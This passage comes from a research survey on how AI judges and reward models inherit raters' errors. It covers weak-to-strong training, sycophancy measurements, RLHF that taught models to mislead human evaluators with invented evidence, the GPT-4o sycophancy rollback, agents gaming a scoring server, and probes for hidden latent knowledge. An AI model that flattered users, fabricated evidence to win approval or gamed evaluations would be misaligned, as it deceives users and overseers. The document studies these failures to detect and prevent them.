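where $A$ is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two imagined worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The supervisors' accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how useful their labels are.

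If a larger student of this kind can represent everything a smaller one can, the formula implies that it copies at least as much of the weaker model's error, because $\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$ stays the same or grows. The larger student may still be more accurate overall, because $A$ shrinks. Copying shows the opposite trend in the GPT-4 family, but the formula assumes linear learning and unlimited data. The formula supports Burns and colleagues' caution about extrapolating from small datasets.

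Li and Cai also prove that a developer without correct labels may be unable to tell whether the student improved on its supervisor. They construct two possible truths that are consistent with the same inputs, supervisor labels and student outputs. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's under one truth and 3 lower under the other. The developer needs at least some correct labels to tell which truth holds, but doesn't have them when training a judge of code too subtle for reviewers.

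### What the supervisor knows and the student doesn't

Under PGR, the student's improvement counts as a sign that the student is using knowledge it already had. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that part of this improvement comes from the supervisor. They repeated the experiment with openly available models and the confidence loss, pairing four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks.

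They first measured how similar each pair's answers were, allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For two-answer questions, their measure in its simplest form is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$.

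Students gained more on tasks where they started out less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between initial similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, so similarity alone explains much less of the gains. They acknowledge that they haven't shown dissimilarity causes the gains.

Goel and colleagues also compared the trained students with strong models trained on correct labels. Where the strong model was right and the supervisor wrong, the students were right 71.9% of the time. On questions with two answers, that means they gave the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28% of the time. Where the supervisor was right and the strong model wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge the supervisor passed on. Some of those correct answers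 may have been lucky, since a guess between two answers is right half the time.

On average, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, the trained students 82.5% and the strong models 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of 0.46. A student that got right everything that either the strong model or the supervisor got right would be 89.2% accurate. The trained students closed only a third of the gap between the supervisors and that higher ceiling. A judge that learned to ignore its raters whenever it disagreed with them would lose anything they knew that it didn't.

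Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without access to the correct ones. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A judge may approve another model's mistake because it would make the same one, like the judge that missed the flaw in the download function. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, which could make this problem worse as models improve.

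### Newer methods and models

Experiments with newer models don't give a single rule for how size affects the outcome. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences from models of the same size or smaller. Its method worked better when the supervisor and student were closer in size, but larger students also gained more. The gains were in alignment scores, which don't measure how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copied.

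*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question, which could help developers avoid overriding good answers with weak labels. After training on one set of science questions, the classifier worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trains students partly on weaker models' failed attempts. It still lists as a limitation that students imitate easily learned errors, and says they can also pick up misaligned behavior from their supervisors.

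The highest PGR on a preference task came from automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a newer Qwen model with 4 billion in choosing between chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing methods and reached 0.97.

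The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. They never saw those labels, but they could use the scores to learn which methods worked. Developers of a judge that surpassed its raters would have no such server for the cases that matter most. The agents tried to game the task. On math problems, one ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer, because that answer was usually right. The researchers disqualified such entries.

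Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for the two best methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. One method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking math and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on math but made results on code worse.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, uses predictions of the supervisor to correct its labels. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example and combines this with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives a function a 30% chance of being the better of two, and the supervisor prefers it. If the supervisor prefers such functions 90% of the time when they are better and 10% when they are worse, Bayes' rule raises the chance to

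$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.79.$$

If the supervisor prefers tidy functions 60% of the time even when they are worse, the chance rises only to 0.39. The method then trains the student on these corrected probabilities, so knowledge of the supervisor's weaknesses helps the student avoid copying them.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own preference data and training systems. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They attribute the small gain to the model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose between two responses immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

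## Measurements of judges trained on real human preferences

Burns and colleagues could count mistakes copied from the rater because they chose the rater and had the correct answers. When people supply the labels, researchers can still measure how often a judge prefers a false answer, compare its choices with people's, and see what happens to a model trained to score well with it. Establishing why the judge chose wrongly is much harder.

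The most direct measurement concerns sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. This judge had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI-generated judgments of harmlessness.

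### How the Claude 2 preference model treated misconceptions

The researchers assembled 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, and from a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them, though a few may still be true. The team asked Claude 2 whether each claim was true and used the probability it gave to "true" to sort the claims into eight groups by difficulty. The easiest group included "Sound can travel through a vacuum", and the hardest included "the sun is yellow when viewed from space".

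In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment, and the preference model scored three kinds of response. The baseline truthful response was a single sentence written by a person, such as "I don't think that's right." The helpful truthful response was a paragraph explaining why the claim was false, and the sycophantic response was a paragraph arguing that it was true. An AI assistant wrote both paragraphs. For the sycophantic one, the researchers told it to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that scored highest with that assistant's own preference model.

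The Claude 2 preference model preferred the sycophantic paragraph to the baseline sentence for 95% of the misconceptions. Because the paragraph was a polished argument and the baseline a bare contradiction, a judge that rewarded explanation could choose the paragraph even if it gave some weight to truth. When both responses explained themselves, the judge usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic paragraph 45% of the time. The sycophantic paragraphs had an advantage because they were selected from thousands, while Sharma and colleagues describe no similar selection for the corrections. The 45% rate therefore indicates how the judge performs against answers chosen to please a judge, as in reinforcement learning, more than how it performs in ordinary conversations.

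Crowd-workers also chose between the helpful corrections and the sycophantic paragraphs. Five people judged each pair, making 1,330 choices in all. They could not look anything up. The misconception belonged to an imaginary user, so the researchers expected the workers to be more reliable than someone who held the belief. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judge and the workers therefore had trouble with the same kinds of claim. A human simulator would show this pattern, but so would a judge that knew less about difficult subjects.

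### Three explanations for a wrong verdict

A judge that prefers the paragraph about the yellow sun may not know what color the sun is from space. It may have learned a surface cue, such as a confident tone, that often went with approval in its training labels. Or it may represent the claim as false and still score the paragraph highly because raters would approve of it. Only the third kind of judge is a human simulator that does not report what it knows.

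Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for the 45% rate, which covers only the hardest eighth of the misconceptions, than for the 95% rate, which covers all of them. Claude 2 gave 84% of the 266 claims less than a 5% chance of being true, so the hardest eighth must all come from the remaining 16%, where it was least sure that the claims were false. Across the full set, it gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance, which makes ignorance a weaker explanation for the 95% rate. But these probabilities came from Claude 2, the assistant, and its preference model may have known more or less than it did.

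Sharma and colleagues also found that a judge could predict raters' choices fairly well without a detailed model of how they think. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, on 23 features such as assertiveness, writing quality and truthfulness. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability, correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on new pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data had reached about 72%.

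Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors in the regression. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. The similar accuracies don't show that the large model worked like a weighted checklist, since the regression and the large model could have been right about different pairs. GPT-4 also needed a good deal of understanding to fill in the checklist.

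To show that a judge has knowledge its judgments don't reflect, researchers need another way to elicit that knowledge. Sharma and colleagues tried adding an exchange to the preference model's input, without changing the model's parameters. In the exchange, the user asked for an assessment of factual accuracy regardless of the user's beliefs, and the assistant agreed.

The researchers then had a sycophantic assistant write 4,096 responses to each misconception and let different judges pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary preference model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that picked a truthful response whenever one existed would still have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, the preference model picked truthful responses more often when given the added request.

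The same parameters could therefore produce more truthful choices than the ordinary score did. This is evidence that the ordinary score left some information unused, though that information may not have been knowledge of the facts. Every claim in the test was meant to be false, so a judge that reacted to the request by favoring any disagreement with the user would also have looked more truthful. Adding true claims would distinguish the two, because a judge that used the facts would favor responses that confirmed those claims. The prompted judge might also still have been predicting approval, but from a user who had asked to be corrected.

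The explanations do make different predictions if researchers have both a way to test the judge's knowledge and human verdicts on the same responses.

| Explanation | Can the same model identify the error another way? | Which wrong responses does the judge prefer? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't know | No | Those on subjects it understands poorly, whether or not they fool raters |
| It learned a surface cue | Possibly | Those that contain the cue, even when raters see through them |
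| It knows and predicts approval | Yes | Those that fool raters |

For the download function, a developer could format the version with no check as neatly as the tidy function. Reviewers would still reject it. If the judge approved it, the judge would be relying on the formatting, since an accurate simulator would predict the rejection. The developer could also make the tidy function messier while keeping its flaw. If reviewers still missed the flaw but the judge's score dropped sharply, that would also suggest the judge was relying on formatting. To show that the judge was withholding something, the developer would also have to show that it had detected the flaw, perhaps with a probe of its internal state.

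The published results for the Claude 2 preference model fill in only part of this table. People compared the sycophantic paragraphs with the helpful corrections, but the paper reports no human choices between those paragraphs and "I don't think that's right", the comparison that produced the 95% rate. Raters, like the model, might have preferred a detailed false paragraph, or they might have noticed it was false. A single judge can also fail for different reasons on different claims.

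### Which raters reward agreement

A judge learns from its raters' choices, whether it learns a cue or simulates the raters. If raters nearly always preferred flattery, a judge could predict their choices without examining the user's claim closely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a less uniform pattern in three sets of human preferences.

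They distinguished appropriate agreement from sycophancy by first asking whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test examples. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, equally agreeable or less agreeable. The gap is the first share minus the last, in percentage points.

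| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF mostly favored agreement when it was deserved. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers to their own prompts, favored it even more when they had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. High stakes roughly doubled the gap in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but reduced it in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9.

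Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project recruited and instructed people affected what it measured. A judge that predicted its raters well would then reproduce the rating habits of a particular group in a particular role. Training on Chatbot Arena would encourage a judge to approve of a user's mistaken moral claim, while training on Community Alignment would slightly encourage it to prefer a challenge. The researchers examined the labels but did not train judges on them, so this prediction is untested.

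They also point out that a judge can learn the wrong rule from correct labels. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly prefer responses that agree, and the judge may learn that raters prefer agreement. It would then reward agreement with false claims too. This failure fits the surface-cue explanation, and more accurate labels of the same kind would not fix it.

Instructions can put the same pressure on a prompted language model acting as a judge. The researchers had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" favored responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on verdicts under such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% under criteria that emphasized the opposite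 values. With 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions. A judge could follow the social-harmony criteria exactly while knowing that the user was wrong, without simulating any rater.

### Predicting one rater and predicting the average

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict a particular person's choices. The study used 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters on conversations from Anthropic's preference data. For each of two tasks, rating helpfulness and rating harmlessness, 21 people judged 100 pairs of responses each and could choose either response or neither. Four language models saw one to eight of a person's earlier judgments, sometimes with that person's spoken reasons or a record of their clicks, and predicted the person's choices on new pairs.

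Averaged over all the set-ups, the predictions were right 48.0% of the time for harmlessness and 51.0% for helpfulness. Always guessing the person's most frequent label would have been right about 49.9% of the time for harmlessness and 46.8% for helpfulness. Neither difference was statistically significant. The best set-up that worked for both tasks, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight judgments with reasons, reached 58.1% and 55.8%. The researchers picked it out of 64 set-ups after seeing the results, so those figures probably overstate its accuracy.

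The models picked up something about individuals. When a rater disagreed with the majority on a pair, the models still predicted that rater's exact choice more than a third of the time. Much of their difficulty came from neutral verdicts. People chose "neutral" for 44% of the harmlessness pairs and 31% of the helpfulness pairs, while the models without examples almost never predicted it. A preference model trained with the pairwise loss described earlier has no neutral option to predict, so this weakness is little evidence of how such a model would perform.

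A judge that fails to predict individual raters may still predict the average rater. Suppose 80% of reviewers miss the flaw in the tidy function and prefer it, and nothing the judge can see indicates which reviewers will catch the flaw. The best prediction for any single reviewer is then "prefers the tidy function", which is right 80% of the time. That is also the reviewer's most frequent label on code of this kind, so no simulation of the reviewer could beat a baseline that always guesses their most frequent label. But a preference model could learn the 80% figure exactly and score the flawed function $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points, above the safe one.

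When a judge learns from many people, their personal quirks partly cancel out, but a blind spot they share does not. The usual training data don't identify which rater made each choice. A preference model may also learn from tens of thousands of labels, whereas the models in this study were given at most eight examples per prediction.

He and colleagues compared their results with the majority verdict of the three people who had judged each pair. That verdict matched individual raters' labels 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a majority of three includes at least two of the raters it is compared with, so the figure could hardly fall below 67%. The results show that the raters' judgments have a shared component, but not that a language model can predict it, because the verdict came from people. The experiment scored models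 against individual raters, so it is weak evidence either way about whether models can simulate the average.

### What optimizing for approval did

The Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses less often repeated users' wrong guesses or their mistakes about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant repeated the mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on writing was more often biased by whether the user liked the text. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training had also contributed. The researchers argue that a judge that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it.

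In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who evaluate a model's outputs. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to solve programming problems. People then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

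The question-answering model was trained against either a judge that had learned from human evaluations of similar arguments or one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. In the table, the error rate is the share of all outputs that people judged wrongly, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
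|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judge trained on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, judge trained on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved of by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, correctness rose and the models misled people much less. Both versions used reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

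Optimizing the learned judges' scores led to outputs that also fooled new human evaluators, so the judges and the people must have shared some weaknesses. The experiment doesn't show that the judges recognized the false arguments. The paper lists the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument as inputs to the judge trained on similar arguments, but doesn't mention the passage. If that list is complete, the judge couldn't check whether a quotation was real. The list may be abbreviated, though, since some of the model's arguments quote the passage accurately. The researchers also tried a probe for incorrect programs, but they applied it to the model that wrote the programs rather than to a judge, and it did little better than chance.

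In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a judge, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 between people's verdicts and whether the programs were correct.

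A model whose judge in training was a pair of tests, with no knowledge of people, still wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the human evaluators wrote, though it had never seen those tests. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, and evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their tests instead. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but such programs usually failed the evaluator's first test. A developer who finds that an assistant misleads reviewers therefore can't infer that its judge was simulating them.

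A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Within days, the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, it said, this weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The users rating these responses were the people being flattered, unlike the crowd-workers who judged an imaginary user's misconceptions. This account suggests that some reward signals can restrain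 sycophancy while others encourage it.

The account gives less detail about how any particular judge worked. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the effect of each change separately. It also did not say whether the ratings trained a learned judge or entered the reward in some other way. Even a reward that simply counted thumbs-up ratings could have pushed the model toward flattery, so the incident is consistent with all three explanations, and also with there being no learned judge behind the new signal.

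OpenAI also relied on signs of user approval when it decided to launch the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI later said that launching the update was the wrong decision.

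## Experiments that look for knowledge a model does not report

Researchers can't tell from a judge's score whether it missed a flaw or detected the flaw and still predicted the rater's approval. Trying a new prompt, as Sharma and colleagues did, may not settle the question, because the prompt may change what the judge works out. To show that a judge had the right answer while giving the rater's, researchers have to examine its internal state as it scores the response.

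### What a linear probe measures

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^T \phi(x) + b\big).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activations that text $x$ produces at one layer, $\theta$ is the probe's weights, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers usually train the probe's weights on examples with known answers and leave the model unchanged. To test a code judge, they could record its activations while it scores functions that experts know to be secure or insecure, train a probe on those activations, and apply the probe to the tidy download function. If the probe classified the function as insecure while the judge approved it, the judge's activations would contain information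 that its score did not reflect.

That information might be left over from pretraining and play no part in the judge's predictions, in which case it would not count as latent knowledge. Researchers can check by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the outputs change. The probe may also learn to detect approval instead of security, like the reporter in the SmartVault, if people are right about every example used to train it.

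### Contrast-consistent search

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed training a probe with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It completes each question $q_i$ in two ways, for example "Is this function secure? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Is this function secure? No" ($x_i^-$). It then looks for a probe that gives the two texts probabilities adding up to 1:

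$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2.$$

A probe could satisfy this condition by always answering 0.5, so a second term rewards confidence:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The full loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over $n$ questions:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L_{\text{consistency}} + L_{\text{confidence}}\big).$$

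A probe that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Before training, the method subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the probe could simply detect which word came last.

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can sort answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues chose which group to call true by checking which choice gave higher accuracy. This requires correct labels, though they also describe a method that doesn't.

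"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS with six models on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across the five models that had not trained on most of these datasets. Those models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for any general bias toward one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

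Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS probes on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt had changed the model's answers without making the correct ones harder to find in its activations.

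### Models trained to answer as Alice or Bob

UnifiedQA's extra errors came from a misleading prompt, but in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained systematic errors into the models themselves. Training rewarded correct answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and answers that followed a mistaken rule when it contained "Bob". Under one such rule, an addition counted as correct only if the first digit of the result was one too high. Under another, a review counted as positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The researchers trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

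A quirky model answering as Bob resembles a human simulator whose rater makes errors the model can learn. The researchers imagined developers who could check only easy questions, so they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

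A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, while one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87. The best of seven methods, a labeled probe that compares the "true" and "false" versions of each question, scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. When training was not limited to easy questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. Recovery was also better in larger, more capable base models, although their training on Bob's labels rewarded his errors.

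Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Later layers still contained the truth in Bob's contexts, where a probe trained on correct labels reached 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. Developers without those labels would have trouble finding it. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of its advantage at the best layer.

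CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used every question, including Bob's. Another unsupervised method fell from 54% to 36%. Such methods are attractive mainly because they can learn from questions nobody can label, but in this experiment those questions made them worse. Results were unreliable on the datasets about capitals and authors because the models had not learned Bob's errors well enough to create a clear gap.

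The researchers also built an alarm that compares a model's internal processing of a question with its processing of Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The alarm works because a quirky model switches between two ways of answering. A judge that simulated its raters on every input might never switch, and then its processing of a subtle flaw would look normal.

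Mallen and colleagues suggest that developers might use a probe on a model that has learned to write insecure code in some contexts. They could train the probe on code whose security they are sure about, then apply it where the model writes vulnerable code. A judge trained only on raters' choices is a harder case because it has no counterpart to Alice, the context in which the quirky models were trained to give true answers to the same kinds of question. That training probably made the truth easier to find in their activations.

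### Measurements that no longer match the truth

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, trained models to predict several measurements of an outcome, but never rewarded them for predicting the outcome itself where it differed from the measurements. In a trusted set of easy examples, the measurements always matched the outcome. A larger untrusted set included "fake positives", in which every measurement looked good but the outcome had not happened. A detection method had to distinguish these from real positives without any correct labels for the untrusted set.

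| Dataset | What the model learns to predict | What the method must find out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of a vault in a Python program | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find in three checks of an AI's profits | Whether the AI met its profit target | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
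| Text properties | Whether a revised text has three features | Whether a particular condition was met | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests of a program | Whether the program is correct | No method improved on the baselines |

The diamond dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. In one fake positive, the code replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness and makes the vault report the right shine and contents. The most successful detection method uses failed attempts at tampering. If the hardness check indicates a diamond but the printed contents do not, something has probably interfered with one of them. Researchers can train a probe to recognize these inconsistent cases, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree. With a small code model, this probe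 distinguished real from fake positives with an AUROC of 0.93.

It is unclear how close that is to the best possible result. The paper reports in its results section that no method came close to a probe trained on the truth, but in its discussion it describes the best methods as almost matching that probe.

Function correctness is the dataset most like a code judge's work. Its trusted examples are functions of at most four lines, and its fake positives are longer functions that pass every listed test but are wrong, like the tidy download function. Roger and colleagues had trouble training models to predict the test results at all, which limited every method. They also doubt that a model must work out whether a program is correct to predict its test results. If a model can predict them without representing correctness, a probe may have nothing to find. The same could be true of a judge that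 predicts approval from a program's length and style.

Their approach to tampering requires more than one measurement, but preference data usually record only one choice for each comparison. Developers could collect verdicts from several raters or combine them with tests, but if every rater and test missed a flaw, there would be no disagreement to learn from. The researchers also used fixed datasets, so no optimizer was searching for examples that would fool the probes.

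### Using a probe as the reward model

A probe that reads truth from a model's activations could replace the usual score in reinforcement learning. In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) tried this with the question-answering model UnifiedQA-v2. The system put each generated answer into a prompt that asked whether the text was truthful, completed the prompt once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations. A probe turned the activations into a reward.

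The first experiments used an unsupervised probe similar to CCS and an older language model, GPT-2 XL. The average reward barely improved, partly because GPT-2 XL often produced nonsense instead of an answer. But the unsupervised probes also failed to separate correct from incorrect answers in a later test that did not depend on what GPT-2 XL wrote.

Macijauskas then switched to a probe trained on 10,000 correct labels and used it to train two versions of Vicuna, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 81.2% for one version and from 69.0% to 87.0% for the other, after at most 8,192 training examples. Scores on TruthfulQA, which was not used in the training, rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

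These gains show that a probe can supply a useful reward, but they provide little evidence about knowledge that raters lack. The successful probe was trained on correct labels, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels might have worked as well. UnifiedQA-v2 had also been trained on the data used to make the task.

The probe was also easy to mislead, and an optimizer can exploit a probe's mistakes just as it can exploit a rater's. The probe often gave high rewards to responses that were neither "yes" nor "no", so Macijauskas had to assign these a reward of −1. Even then, every training run broke down before it had used all the data.

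### Whose belief a probe finds

CCS assumes that few features of a model other than its knowledge will satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy them. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe gives $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Its loss is then

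$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0,$$

which is the lowest possible value. If $h$ stands for "a rater would call this function secure", a probe that repeats every one of the rater's mistakes is perfect by this standard. A second theorem shows that researchers can convert any CCS probe into one that gives any other set of answers with the same loss.

The theorems don't establish that training will find such a probe, or that such a probe could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens in practice by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, then did no better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive. Many had learned to detect which word had been added.

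In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated what she thought of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt gave Alice's general outlook but not her answer to each question. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned her view, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

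Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist with more sophisticated methods. A language model learns to represent what many people believe, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A probe may therefore find the beliefs of someone the model is simulating. Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, also criticized such probes. Macijauskas cites that paper and an essay by Fabien Roger as showing that CCS doesn't always carry over to new cases and that other features could satisfy its conditions.

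The objection is especially serious for a preference model. It is trained to predict whether a rater would approve, so approval is probably among the most prominent features in its activations. An unsupervised probe might find that feature and classify the tidy download function as secure, even if the judge had also represented the flaw.

Defenders of probing can point out that the models' activations still contained information about the truth in these experiments. Plots of Chinchilla's activations still separated positive from negative reviews, though less clearly than they separated "Banana" from "Shed". Alice's influence also varied by model, and for an instruction-trained version of T5, the prompt had to repeat her opinion emphatically to produce an equally clear effect. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a new unsupervised method to address the problem.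 It notes that CCS removes the most obvious difference between the paired texts, but that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

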